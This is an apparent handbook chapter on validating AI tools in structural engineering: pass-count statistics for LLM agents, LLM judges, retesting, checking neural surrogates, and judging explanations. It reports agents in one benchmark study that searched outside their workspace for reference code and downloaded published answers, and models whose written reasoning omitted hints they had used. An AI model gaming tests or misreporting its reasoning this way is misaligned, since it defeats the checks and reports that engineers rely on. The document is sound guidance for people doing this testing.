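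Demanding a perfect record has a drawback, because good tools often fail the test. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, a chapter of a handbook on damage-tolerant aircraft design, notes that an inspection method with a true detection rate of 97.6% has only about an even chance of finding 29 cracks out of 29. The office can allow a failure if it runs more trials. With one failure allowed in n trials, the condition becomes

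pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

If one failure is allowed, the office needs at least 46 trials to show 90% reliability with 95% confidence. A tool that is 97.6% reliable passes this test about 70% of the time. If two failures are allowed, the office needs 61 trials. It should not apply either allowance to errors it has forbidden outright.

The office has to choose the number of trials before testing starts. Suppose it plans 29 runs, sees one failure and adds 17 more runs in the hope of reaching 45 passes out of 46. A tool with a reliability of exactly 90% can now pass with either 29 out of 29 or 45 out of 46, which raises its probability of passing from under 5% to about 7%. If an engineer repairs the tool after the failure, the count starts again because the earlier results came from a different tool.

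### The comparison with material allowables

Aircraft engineers already use probabilities of this kind for metals. Specimens of the same alloy break at different stresses, so designers use an allowable, a strength that most of the material exceeds. The research organisation Battelle, which maintains the main handbook of these values, defines the types in *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024). A B-basis value is a strength that at least 90% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. An A-basis value uses 99% instead of 90%, unless the minimum in the material specification is lower, when that minimum applies.

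The US rule for large aircraft, in eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, ties the required probability to the consequences of a failure. If a single member carries the load and the component would lose its structural integrity if that member failed, the designer needs 99% probability with 95% confidence. If other members could safely take over the load, 90% probability is enough. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues match these levels with 299 and 29 consecutive passes, respectively. The comparison gives engineers a familiar reason to demand more evidence where no later step would catch an error.

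They also list an S-basis, which they set at 50% and five passes. Their arithmetic is correct, but they misuse the term. Battelle defines an S-basis value as a 99% value that fails to meet the A-basis requirements for sample size or for how well a statistical distribution fits the data. An aerospace engineer who read "S-basis" in a test report might mistake a tool that works half the time for one that narrowly missed the highest grade.

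The analogy has a more basic limit. A bar slightly weaker than its allowable will usually survive, because loads in service rarely reach the design load and designers add safety factors. When an agent fails a run, the result is wrong, and there may be no margin to cover the error. A tool with 99% reliability is therefore not as safe as a part designed with A-basis values. The aircraft rule also lets designers use higher strengths than usual if they test a specimen of each item before use. This is closer to everyday work with LLMs, where an engineer who checks every output relies less on the tool's statistics.

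### What repeated runs can hide

The bounds depend on assumptions that are easy to break. Generazio's NASA paper on crack inspection, *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability*, lists four conditions for the binomial calculation: a fixed number of trials, independent trials, only two possible outcomes, and the same true probability of success in every trial.

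An office can meet the last condition by running one case 299 times, but the 99% bound then applies only to that case and shows almost nothing about a beam with a cantilever or a load at midspan. If the office instead draws 299 different tasks at random from its real work and runs each once, the bound applies to that mix of work. If it runs 30 cases ten times each and all 300 runs pass, a cautious office would count them as 30 independent trials of its work, which support a reliability of about 90%. The repeats add information about consistency on those 30 cases.

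Hand-picked edge cases are not a random sample, so the office should report their results separately. If 270 ordinary tasks and 29 edge cases all pass, the results still support a claim of only 90% reliability on edge cases.

Runs may also depend on each other without anyone noticing. An agent can copy the previous run's output if it finds it in its working folder, and a chat assistant with a memory can recall a correction from an earlier run. Each run should start with an empty folder, a new conversation and no stored answers. Spreading the runs over several days also helps, because a temporary fault at the provider could otherwise affect all or none of them.

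Leaked answers are harder to rule out. An LLM's training data may include a published worked example, and an agent may find the solution while it works. In early runs by Hamdi and colleagues, agents tried to find the reference code outside their workspace, so the researchers blocked their access to it. The agents still had internet access, and some downloaded material from the public collection for an earlier version of the benchmark. An office should build most of its cases from its own projects, change the dimensions and loads, and store the expected results where the agent cannot read them.

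The office can also leak the answers itself. If an engineer adjusts the instructions until every case passes, those cases no longer show how the agent handles new work. Trying many versions also makes a lucky pass more likely. An agent with a reliability of 85% passes ten runs in a row about 20% of the time. If the office tests five equally good versions of its instructions, the chance that at least one passes all ten is two in three. The office should keep some cases out of development and use them only to test the final version.

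Failures also compound over a long task. If an agent performs 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To reach 95% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that no step repairs an earlier error. If a check after each step caught and corrected nine errors out of ten, each step would fail only 0.1% of the time and the whole task would succeed 98% of the time. The office should still test the complete task, because testing the steps separately would not detect errors in passing results from one to the next.

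### Using a language model as the judge

A script can check a calculated sag, but it cannot easily check whether a report explains why the beam is treated as simply supported. For such criteria, testers often use an LLM judge, a model that grades another model's output against written instructions. Judges save time, but they can make mistakes, which affect the measured reliability.

In the GKN study, the judge assessed whether each script had handled the four changes in the load delivery, and a separate calculation compared the loads with reference values. A run had to pass both checks. The company's expert reviewed the judge's verdicts and agreed with all ten. This is weak evidence that the judge was reliable, because all ten runs had passed and a judge that approved everything would have matched the expert equally well. The judge was also the same model as the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, so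 it may have overlooked the same problems.

Hamdi and colleagues asked three judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, to classify how agents had failed to catch their own errors in 249 runs. All three chose identical sets of labels in 104 cases. The other 145 went to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, which saw the evidence and the anonymous verdicts and was instructed not to follow the majority. The 58% rate of disagreement would probably be lower in an ordinary pass/fail test, because choosing among several overlapping labels is harder. Still, it shows that one judge's opinion can depend heavily on the choice of model.

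To calibrate a judge, the office should collect outputs that include plenty of failures, adding deliberate errors if there are too few. Two experts should grade the outputs independently, settle their disagreements, and compare the result with the judge's grades. They should count missed errors and false alarms separately. If 95 of 100 outputs are good, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses all five bad ones. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance, is zero for this judge.

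The table of straight passes also applies to judges. A judge that catches all of 29 different planted errors has shown a detection rate of at least 90% for errors of that kind, at 95% confidence. If a judge catches only half of the failures, 299 recorded passes support a reliability of 98% instead of 99%, because the true failure rate could be twice as high.

When the judge and the experts disagree, the criterion is often vague, and rewriting it may help more than changing the judge. For example, "the report states its assumptions clearly" is partly a matter of opinion, and could be replaced with "the report names the support condition at each end", which can be checked against the text. The office should also keep the judge's version and instructions the same, and recalibrate the judge when either changes.

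### When to test again

According to Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, any change to the model, the system instructions, the tools or the documentation requires rerunning the same cases before the agent goes back into use. Even a small correction to a manual justifies repeating the whole test, because nobody can reliably predict which words will affect an LLM. With automatic scoring, a rerun takes mostly computing time. The office can begin with three runs per case and stop as soon as a forbidden error appears, since stopping early on a failure cannot make a bad tool pass.

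The software around the model belongs on the list too. In the tests by Hamdi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna solved a three-dimensional vibration problem in all five trials when it only wrote the code. In OpenHands, a general framework for coding agents that lets the model run and revise its work, it finished all five trials but solved the problem in none. The hosting company can also change. During the same study, one provider withdrew a DeepSeek model, and the researchers had to complete nine of its 85 runs in each test elsewhere.

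The office should compare the old and new versions case by case. A new model can raise the average score from 95% to 96% and still get wrong a type of beam that the old one always got right. A better score on public benchmarks does not remove the need for this comparison. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy had risen. Newer models may be more consistent, but the office has to test them on its own cases to find out.

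New work can require a test even if the tool has not changed. For example, if the test cases cover steel beams of 4 to 12 m, another 8 m steel beam is within the tested range, but the first timber beam is not.

### Sampling results in service

A test set goes out of date as projects and users change, so the office also needs to examine real outputs. Makers of safety-critical products also keep checking after qualification. The NASA guidebook by Koshti and colleagues includes process monitoring to confirm that inspections in the field remain as good as in the demonstration. *Using Statistical Process Control to Protect Allowables* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes similar controls that Boeing uses for materials.

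A simple plan is for an expert to recheck five randomly chosen outputs a week, without relying on the agent's own explanation. After twelve weeks the expert has checked 60. If 5% of all the agent's outputs are wrong, there is a 95% chance that the sample contains at least one of them. The outputs have to be chosen at random because engineers report only the errors they notice. High-consequence uses should have a larger sample, with their results reported separately so that the extra checks do not distort the overall rate.

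An agent's stated confidence can help to select further outputs for checking, but only if it tends to be higher for successes than for failures. Rabanser and colleagues test this by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. A result near 50% is no better than a coin toss, and the office should then ignore the stated confidence. The office can also monitor how often the agent asks questions, how often its tool calls fail and how much engineers alter its output. A sudden change in any of these does not prove an error, but it is a good reason to rerun the test set.

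The office should decide in advance what will make it stop using the agent. In high-consequence work, one forbidden error might be enough, while a wording fault can wait for the next revision. The engineer who investigates an error should add it to the test set and write several new cases of the same kind. If the repaired agent passes only the original case, the repair may work only for that beam.

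## Validating trained models that stand in for a simulation

A surrogate model normally gives the same answer each time it runs on the same design, so repeating a trial shows little about the model. Engineers have to test it on different designs instead, and the results depend heavily on which designs they choose.

### How a surrogate learns

In *Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation*, Kunz and Choudhary (2026) describe a small structural example. They used a finite element solver to calculate the stresses in 11 flat steel plates, ten of them with holes, each under 20 pulling loads. Their network represents a plate as a mesh of points. Its inputs are the load, the distances between neighbouring points and the type of each point, such as "hole edge" or "fixed edge". In each of 20 rounds, the network updates every point using information from its neighbours,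 and a final step converts the result into a stress.

The network's weights start random, so its first predictions are meaningless. Training compares the predicted stresses with the solver's, averages the squared differences and changes the weights slightly to reduce that average. Kunz and Choudhary repeated this 10,000 times over all 220 solutions. The trained network predicts the stresses in a plate in under a second.

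The network fits patterns in the solver's results, including any errors, rather than solving the equations of equilibrium. NASA warns in its *Handbook for Models and Simulations* (2026) that a surrogate takes on all the assumptions and limitations of the model it is based on and adds its own. If a firm had trained a surrogate on the faulty slab model that CROSS reported, in which a wall helped to hold up the floor, the surrogate would have underestimated the reinforcement needed in every similar slab.

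### Why mesh refinement has no equivalent

Engineers can estimate a solver's discretisation error, which comes from dividing the structure into pieces of finite size. Suppose they analyse a bracket on three meshes, halving the size of the elements each time, and get peak stresses of 184, 196 and 199 MPa. The observed order of accuracy is

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the results on the fine, medium and coarse meshes and r is the refinement ratio, here 2. The formula gives p = 2, so each halving cuts the error to a quarter. Richardson extrapolation then puts the remaining error at (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1), or 1 MPa, and the fully refined result at 200 MPa. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, multiply the size of this estimate by a safety factor of 1.25 if the observed order is close to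 the theoretical one, and by 3 if it is not.

No comparable procedure exists for most trained models. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, explain that most neural networks have no known theoretical convergence rate, and that there is no general rule for enlarging a network as the data grow. Training can also settle on mediocre weights, and the error then stops falling. They still recommend retraining with different data samples and random starting weights, and reporting how much the error changes.

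A trained model's error can fall slowly as the network or its training set grows. In *AeroZoo*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) enlarged a network for car aerodynamics from 20 million to 354 million parameters, but its error in surface pressure changed by less than 3%. Each doubling of the training cases, up to the 400 available, cut the error by about 12%. Their fitted curve levels off only 21% below the error they reached, so training on more variants of the same car would probably never halve that error.

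### Three tests on unfamiliar designs

Three studies from 2026 compare familiar cases with unfamiliar ones. Two are the plates study and *AeroZoo*. The third, *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026), tested five networks trained on 436 simulations of one type of saloon car.

| Study | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | Speed |
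|---|---|---|---|
| Kunz and Choudhary: stress in plates | R² above 0.99 for most trained plates under new loads | R² of 0.97 for a hexagonal hole, 0.71 for a triangle, 0.32 for a figure-8, below 0 for a large J-shape | Under 1 second, against minutes to hours for finite element analysis in general |
| Nerrise and colleagues: surface pressure on vehicles | About 4% error for the best two networks | 73–127% error for the same two on four other vehicle datasets | Milliseconds to seconds, against hours |
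| Sharpe and colleagues: air speed around objects | Average error of 8.2% of the inlet speed for the best network | Error 3.8 to 8.4 times as high with new enclosures or new arrangements of inlets and outlets | Seconds, against hours |

An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and an R² of 0 is no better than using the plate's average stress at every point. R² can mislead when the stress is almost uniform, because even small errors then give a poor score. The network scored −0.01 on the plate without a hole, where the stress is almost uniform, at the lowest test load, although that plate was in the training set. The stresses in these elastic plates are proportional to the load, so an engineer could have scaled a solver result exactly, without a network. The meshes also had only about 800 points each, which an ordinary solver handles in a fraction of a second. The study is useful as a test of new shapes,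 but it does not show that the network saves time.

In the vehicle study, some of the networks' predictions were worse than predicting zero pressure everywhere, which would have had an error of 100%. The datasets also differed in solver, turbulence model, scale and air speed, so the new shapes were not the only cause. Retraining one of the two best networks on ten simulations of each new vehicle type reduced its error on those types to between 8% and 24%, but its error on the original cars rose from about 4% to between 20% and 24%. After any retraining, engineers need to validate the old range again as well as the new one.

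Sharpe and colleagues trained their networks on a much wider mix of shapes, from aircraft to machine parts, each in one of eight enclosures. When they left out whole families of shapes, the error barely changed. New enclosures raised it much more, and even the best network did worse than simply assuming uniform flow. This makes physical sense, since adding a second inlet raised the force coefficient on the same car from 0.026 to 0.55. Even on familiar cases, the network's error was about six times the change that a finer mesh produced in the solver's results.

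### A validation procedure

Suppose a firm has trained a surrogate on several thousand analyses of aluminium brackets. Engineers should first write down its domain of use, for example L-shaped brackets with one to three round holes, a thickness of 4 to 12 mm, a bolted base and static loads up to 20 kN. They should also list what the training runs left out, such as vibration or permanent deformation.

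The test set should consist of whole geometries or load regimes left out of training. The 220 plate solutions contain about 180,000 points, and if the testers had picked test points at random, almost every one would have had neighbours in the training set. Picking whole simulations at random is little better, because the network would have been trained on the same plate under other loads. The firm should keep all the runs of a bracket in the same set, and hold out the kind of change it expects in future projects. If customers often ask for new mounting positions, it should leave an entire mounting position out of training.

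The average error can be small even when a model is badly wrong where a part is most likely to fail. If the predicted stress in a bracket is wrong by 1 MPa at 9,900 points and by 40 MPa at 100 points around a hole, the average error is only 1.4 MPa, but the bracket may crack at the hole. Kunz and Choudhary found the largest errors at hole edges, where the stress is highest. The validation report should give the error in the peak stress, the error near holes and corners, and the error for the bracket the model predicted worst in the test set.

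The quantity used to measure a model's error also matters. *The norm, not the labels* (Cao and Song, 2026) ranked several networks for solid parts with cavities. The network with the smallest displacement error had a von Mises stress error 5.3 times that of another network. Engineers compare von Mises stress, which combines the stresses in all directions, with the metal's strength. It depends on how displacement changes from point to point, so a small ripple in the displacements can cause a large error in stress. Training a network to reduce the energy of the stress error, instead of the displacement error, cut its median von Mises error to about a sixth.

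Some errors show up without a solver result. The forces at the supports must balance the loads, a bolted face must not move, and the air that enters a duct in steady flow must leave it. Cao and Song add an energy check for elastic structures:

Π = ½uᵀKu − Fᵀu

where u is the list of predicted displacements, K the stiffness matrix and F the loads. The true solution has the lowest possible energy, and an undeformed structure has zero. If Π is positive, the prediction is worse than assuming that nothing moves, and the case should go back to the solver. The check catches only gross failures. For a spring that should stretch by 10 mm, it accepts any prediction between 0 and 20 mm.

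Fluid engineers can calculate how far a predicted flow violates the governing equations. *NeuroForge* (2026) reports this violation for a network trained on aerofoils and then tested on a cylinder. Over the whole flow, the violation was larger for the cylinder than for the network's good aerofoil predictions. But in both cases it was concentrated near the surface, so its location did not show where the prediction was wrong. The test covered only one new shape.

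The firm also needs a check for inputs outside the training range. Limits on each dimension help but miss unusual combinations, such as a very thin bracket with three large holes. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) measure the average distance from a new aerofoil to its five nearest training shapes. They divide it by the 99th percentile of the same distance within the training set, so a value above 1 marks an unusual shape. Of 3,405 aerofoils that came up during design optimisation, 99.6% were above 1 and the median was 6.9, so an optimiser can evidently leave the training range quickly.

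Distance in shape does not account for differences in loads or supports, and a model's predictions can be wrong even for a shape close to its training set. One network in the vehicle study had an error of 127% on production cars and 74% on simplified square-backed bodies, although the production cars were closer to its training set.

Engineers should rerun the solver on important designs, including those near a limit, those that failed a check and any chosen by an optimiser. Optimised designs need particular care because an optimiser that searches 1,000 brackets for the lowest predicted stress tends to pick one whose stress the surrogate has underestimated.

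### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

Engineers can also estimate a surrogate's uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several networks on the same solver runs, each with different random starting weights, and compare the predictions. If five networks predict peak stresses between 178 and 183 MPa for one bracket and between 140 and 230 MPa for another, the second bracket needs a solver run. Close agreement is less informative than wide disagreement, because networks trained on the same brackets can make the same mistake.

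A Gaussian process gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. It assumes that similar designs have similar results, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly that similarity fades. With a common kernel and a single exact solver result, the standard deviation at a distance d from the known design is

σ = s√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

where s is the uncertainty far from any data and ℓ is the distance over which results stay similar. Suppose only the position of a hole changes, with s = 20 MPa and ℓ = 10 mm. The standard deviation is zero at the known position, 9.4 MPa at 5 mm and 19.8 MPa at 20 mm. It can never exceed 20 MPa, however strange the design, because s is an assumption or a value fitted to earlier data.

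Jakeman and colleagues say that Gaussian processes work well for a single output with few inputs and little data, but that standard versions require too much computation for large datasets. They also caution that the uncertainty estimate usually covers only one source of uncertainty and leaves out errors in the solver or the loads.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a surrogate's past errors to build an interval that contains the solver's result with a stated probability. *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (2025) contrasts this provable guarantee with the estimated distributions that ensembles and Gaussian processes produce. The method works with any surrogate and needs only solver results that were not used in training.

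1. Train the surrogate and freeze it.
2. Run the solver on n further brackets, the calibration set, and record the size of the surrogate's error in peak stress for each.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the firm accepts.
4. Report each new prediction plus or minus this error.

With 199 calibration errors and a target of 95%, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the half-width of the interval is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 12 MPa and the surrogate predicts 180 MPa for a new bracket, the interval runs from 168 to 192 MPa. An engineer working to a limit of 200 MPa could keep this design for the next stage. If the prediction were 190 MPa, the upper end would be 202 MPa, which is over the limit, and the engineer would need to run the solver.

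The proof works by ranking the new bracket's unknown error by size among the 199 known ones. If all 200 brackets come from the same source and their order carries no information (statisticians call such cases exchangeable), the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It therefore falls among the 190 smallest with a probability of 190/200, or 95%. The proof does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or the surrogate to be accurate, though a poor surrogate gets a wide interval. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases, and with exactly 19 its half-width is the largest of their errors.

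The 95% is an average over brackets. If nine brackets in ten are ordinary and the interval covers 99% of those, it could cover only 59% of the rest and still reach 95% overall. The firm can widen the interval for difficult brackets by dividing each calibration error by the spread of an ensemble's predictions for that bracket, then multiplying the interval width calculated from these scaled errors by the spread for the new bracket. This often helps, but the guarantee is still an average over all brackets.

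The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 cases, the true coverage of a particular interval typically differs from 95% by one or two percentage points. If the firm wants 95% confidence that its own interval covers at least 95% of future brackets, it should use the 195th smallest error instead of the 190th.

The guarantee does not apply to a new kind of geometry. If the 199 calibration brackets all have round holes and the new one has a J-shaped slot, its error may well be larger than all the others, so it is no longer equally likely to take any position in the ranking. The interval stays at ±12 MPa, so its width does not reveal the problem. Optimisation causes the same problem even with familiar shapes, because a bracket chosen for its predicted stress is not a random draw. Calibrating on 199 points from a single bracket also fails, because those points do not capture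 the variation between brackets.

Statisticians can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weights depend on how much more often each kind of case occurs in the new work than in the old. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) notes that these ratios are generally unavailable for surrogates of physical simulations. A firm with a new type of bracket therefore usually has to run the solver on a fresh sample of that type. The resulting interval describes only the surrogate's distance from the solver's answer and does not include the solver's own error.

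### How the simulation standards apply

The existing standards for simulation cover much of this. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes V&V 10 for solid mechanics and V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer. V&V 20 compares a simulation with an experiment and combines the uncertainties in the comparison. Kirsch and colleagues extended its formula to a neural network that predicts the lift and drag of an aerofoil:

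U_val = √(U_num² + U_input² + U_D² + U_surr²)

The terms are the uncertainties from the mesh, the inputs, the experiment and the surrogate. If the first three are 2%, 1% and 2%, the total is 3%, and a surrogate term of 3% raises it to 4.2%. The surrogate term was estimated from the scatter over 100 runs of the network. Like the spread of an ensemble, this scatter cannot reveal an error common to all the runs. The input uncertainty was left out for lack of time and resources.

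V&V 40 helps engineers judge how much evidence a model needs. ASME wrote it for medical devices but considers it general enough for other fields. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies it to a conventional simulation of a fatigue test on part of an artificial knee.

NASA's handbook explicitly subjects surrogates built with machine learning to the same credibility and risk evaluations as other models when they support critical decisions. NASA (2024) revised the underlying standard, NASA-STD-7009B, to require a risk assessment. The standard separates the capability of a model from the credibility of a particular result. For the bracket surrogate, the capability assessment would cover the held-out tests and the origin of the training runs. The results assessment would cover whether this bracket lies within the domain of use, where its loads came from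 and how uncertain the answer is. The standard is binding only where a NASA programme or other directive cites it, but an engineering office could use its headings as a checklist.

ASME also has a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, which has yet to settle on a method. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, a 2025 presentation by its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that the subcommittee had recently given priority to a framework for assessing such models. Kaizer's proposal covers models that predict physical values. It sets out statements that must be true of any credible model, and the assessment depends on whether engineers can reasonably demonstrate each one. It treats physics-based models as a special case, about which engineers know more than the data alone show. Because the framework is still a proposal,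 engineers who need an established procedure have to adapt the older standards.

### Early design and final substantiation

Software vendors have a good case for surrogates in early design. Nerrise and colleagues, most of whom work at the simulation software supplier Siemens, point out that car designers evaluate hundreds of shapes before they settle on one, and that a single flow simulation can take hours. A surrogate lets them try far more shapes. At this stage they mainly need to rank the options, and an error of 4% does little harm if the options differ by 20%. A later simulation will expose most wrong choices.

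The saving depends on how often the firm uses the surrogate. If the surrogate needs 400 solver runs for training and 199 for calibration, it saves runs in a study of 5,000 brackets, but a study of 300 would need fewer runs with the solver alone. Cao and Song also found that their networks did not beat classical methods on linear elastic problems. A standard iterative solver took at most a few times as long as a network to reach the same accuracy.

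A surrogate is harder to justify for final substantiation, the formal evidence that a part is strong enough. Only a few designs remain by then, so speed matters less, and there may be no later check to catch an error. Jakeman and colleagues consider good performance on separate test data insufficient even to verify a surrogate, and Cunha and colleagues also require quantified uncertainty and traceability before engineers use such a model. The final design is also often unusual, because the team has spent months moving away from earlier ones. According to *Residual-Guided Multi-Step Conditional Generation for Fast Airfoil Flow Field Prediction* (2026), errors outside the training range often rise "sharply and uncontrollably". For a long-established family of brackets with a large margin of safety, a well-calibrated surrogate might be accurate enough, but a few solver runs take little extra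 work and provide evidence that a reviewer can follow.

Engineers can also use a surrogate and a conventional solver together. Lei and colleagues gave the surrogate's prediction to a conventional flow solver as its starting point. The solver then corrected the prediction until the residual, which measures how far a result violates the flow equations, fell below a set limit. In 200 matched cases this was 5.8 times as fast as starting from uniform flow. Over 16,399 cases with mostly unfamiliar aerofoils, 95% of the surrogate's drag coefficients were within 0.0047 of the reference before correction and within 0.0000024 after it. In 533 cases the residual was still above the limit after the 12 seconds allowed, but the solver reports the residual, so an engineer can see which results need more work.

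## Judging a tool's explanations

If a surrogate predicts a peak stress of 170 MPa in a new bracket, a reviewer will want to know why the stress is so high. An LLM that recommends a beam usually adds reasons even if nobody asks for them. A convincing explanation can accompany a wrong result, so engineers have to judge the explanation as well as the result.

### What engineers need from an explanation

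A useful explanation lets an engineer do something she could not do with the result alone. It may expose a wrong assumption, such as fixed ends on a beam that rests on simple supports. It may show which inputs affect the result most, so she knows which to check twice. It may give her reasons she can repeat to a checker or client who questions the choice.

*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) points out that coding assistants often describe what their code does, but not why it fits the project, which alternatives they considered or what trade-offs they made. Similarly, a tool might clearly explain the formula for a beam's sag but give no reason for assuming simple supports.

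In regulated industries, engineers spend more time checking a tool's output when the tool doesn't explain it. A car industry engineer told Shah and colleagues that the team checks every generated diagram by hand for compliance with rules such as ISO 26262. An aerospace engineer described a cycle of trusting the tool, verifying its output and then deciding whether to trust it again. But ISO 26262 mainly requires traceable requirements and a verified design, which a team can achieve without knowing why a drawing tool placed a box where it did. An explanation can speed up the tracing and verification but cannot replace them.

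A firm that requires explainability should state what the tool must explain, to whom and in what situation, as the definition quoted by Shah and colleagues suggests. Nobody can test the requirement "The tool shall be explainable". A testable version would be: "For any predicted stress above 80% of the limit, the tool shall show the stress engineer which three dimensions account for most of the difference from the reference bracket."

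### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. Many tools use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and S runs over every group of inputs that does not contain i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the model's prediction when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others have baseline values, for example those of a reference bracket. In other words, the method switches the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that input i causes.

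Suppose the new bracket differs from the reference in two ways. Its plate is thinner (A), and its hole is closer to the bend (B).

| Changes from the reference bracket | Predicted peak stress |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 MPa |
| A: thinner plate | 130 MPa |
| B: hole closer to the bend | 120 MPa |
| Both | 170 MPa |

If A comes first, it adds 30 MPa and B then adds 40. If B comes first, it adds 20 MPa and A then adds 50. A's contribution is the average of 30 and 50, which is 40 MPa, and B's is the average of 40 and 20, which is 30 MPa. Together they account for the full 70 MPa difference between the two brackets.

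An engineer could easily mistake the hole's 30 MPa contribution for the effect of moving it back, which would lower the stress by 40 MPa, from 170 to 130. The figures differ because the two changes reinforce each other, and the Shapley value splits the extra 20 MPa equally between them. To find out what a design change would do, she should run the surrogate on the changed design. The contributions always add up to the difference between the two predictions, even if both predictions are wrong, so the total can't be used to check their accuracy.

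The choice of baseline can change the explanation. If the reference bracket already had the thin plate, its predicted stress would be 130 MPa. The thickness would then contribute nothing and the hole would contribute 40 MPa, although the new bracket and its predicted stress have not changed. Anyone who reports the hole as "the main cause" therefore has to name the reference bracket. The best baseline is usually a design the reviewer knows, such as the previous approved version.

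Correlated inputs can also make attributions unreliable. Suppose the firm has always used larger bolts on thicker plates. A network can then predict the training results equally well from the plate thickness or the bolt diameter, so two equally accurate networks may give opposite attributions. The attribution method separates the inputs by running the network on combinations such as a thin plate with large bolts. These combinations were not in the training data, so the network may predict them badly.

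Some versions of the method avoid such combinations by filling in values that usually occur together, but they can give credit to an input that the network ignores. Suppose a network uses only the thickness, predicting 100 MPa for a typical bracket and 140 MPa for this one. If the thickness can always be worked out from the bolt diameter, knowing either one is enough to predict 140 MPa, so each is credited with 20 MPa, half of the difference. An engineer who read this attribution might change the bolt diameter and be surprised that the prediction stayed the same. It is safer to report a single contribution for a group of correlated inputs.

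An attribution can also look sensible when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem with a 2009 brain imaging study. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found apparent brain activity related to emotions, because they had not corrected for the large number of statistical comparisons. The paper warns that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. An office can check its own tool by running the attribution on an untrained copy of the surrogate. If the coloured map still highlights the edges of the holes, the pattern probably comes from the mesh or the attribution method, so it is not evidence that the network has learned where stress concentrates.

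### Asking what would reverse the result

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would reverse a recommendation. Software usually searches for the smallest change that moves the result across the limit. For the 6 m beam from the earlier examples, which sags 10 mm against a limit of about 17 mm, an engineer can calculate such changes from the formula.

| Input | Actual value | Value at which the beam starts to fail |
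|---|---|---|
| Load | 10 kN/m | 16.6 kN/m |
| Span | 6 m | 7.1 m |
| Second moment of area | 8,000 cm⁴ | 4,800 cm⁴ |

These answers are often more useful than attributions, because they show how much margin the design has. If the client may later turn the room into an archive with a load of 17 kN/m, the engineer knows at once that the beam is too small. Counterfactuals can also expose wrong premises. The same beam would sag about 96 mm with one end fixed and the other free, so a tool that reported no difference after a support was removed would be using the wrong model.

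The search needs limits, because many changes can reverse a result and some are useless. The beam would also fail if its steel's stiffness fell to 127 GPa, but no ordinary structural steel is that flexible. Somebody also has to decide how to compare unlike changes, such as 1 mm of plate thickness and 1 kN of load, before the software can identify the smallest.

For a surrogate, the engineer should confirm the reported change with the solver, because the search for a reversal, much like an optimiser, can end up at a design for which the surrogate is wrong. The engineer can spot some errors without running the solver. Suppose the surrogate predicts 180 MPa for a bracket with an 8 mm plate, and the limit is 200 MPa. In simple bending, stress is inversely proportional to the square of the thickness, so it should reach the limit at about 7.6 mm. If the reported reversal is a thicker plate of 9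 mm, the surrogate has probably learned the relationship backwards.

An engineer can also ask an LLM what would change its recommendation. The reply is only a prediction, which the engineer can test by changing the input and running the model again. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) discusses a related measure, simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour when the inputs change. The paper treats this as separate from whether the explanation helps them judge if an answer is correct.

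### Testing a model's written reasoning

Before they answer, many current LLMs write a chain of thought, a working text in which they try approaches and check intermediate results. The answer often contains a shorter explanation. Either text is faithful if it reports what produced the result. The model generates its explanation token by token, like any other text, so it can give a textbook reason for a choice that had another cause.

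Researchers test faithfulness with planted hints. They ask a model a question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that an expert prefers option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In an engineering version, the hint could be an old drawing in the project folder that shows a different beam size from the model's first answer.

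In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the written reasoning with the final answer and found large differences between the two in several models with downloadable weights.

| Model | Mentioned the hint in the working text | Mentioned the hint in the answer |
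|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
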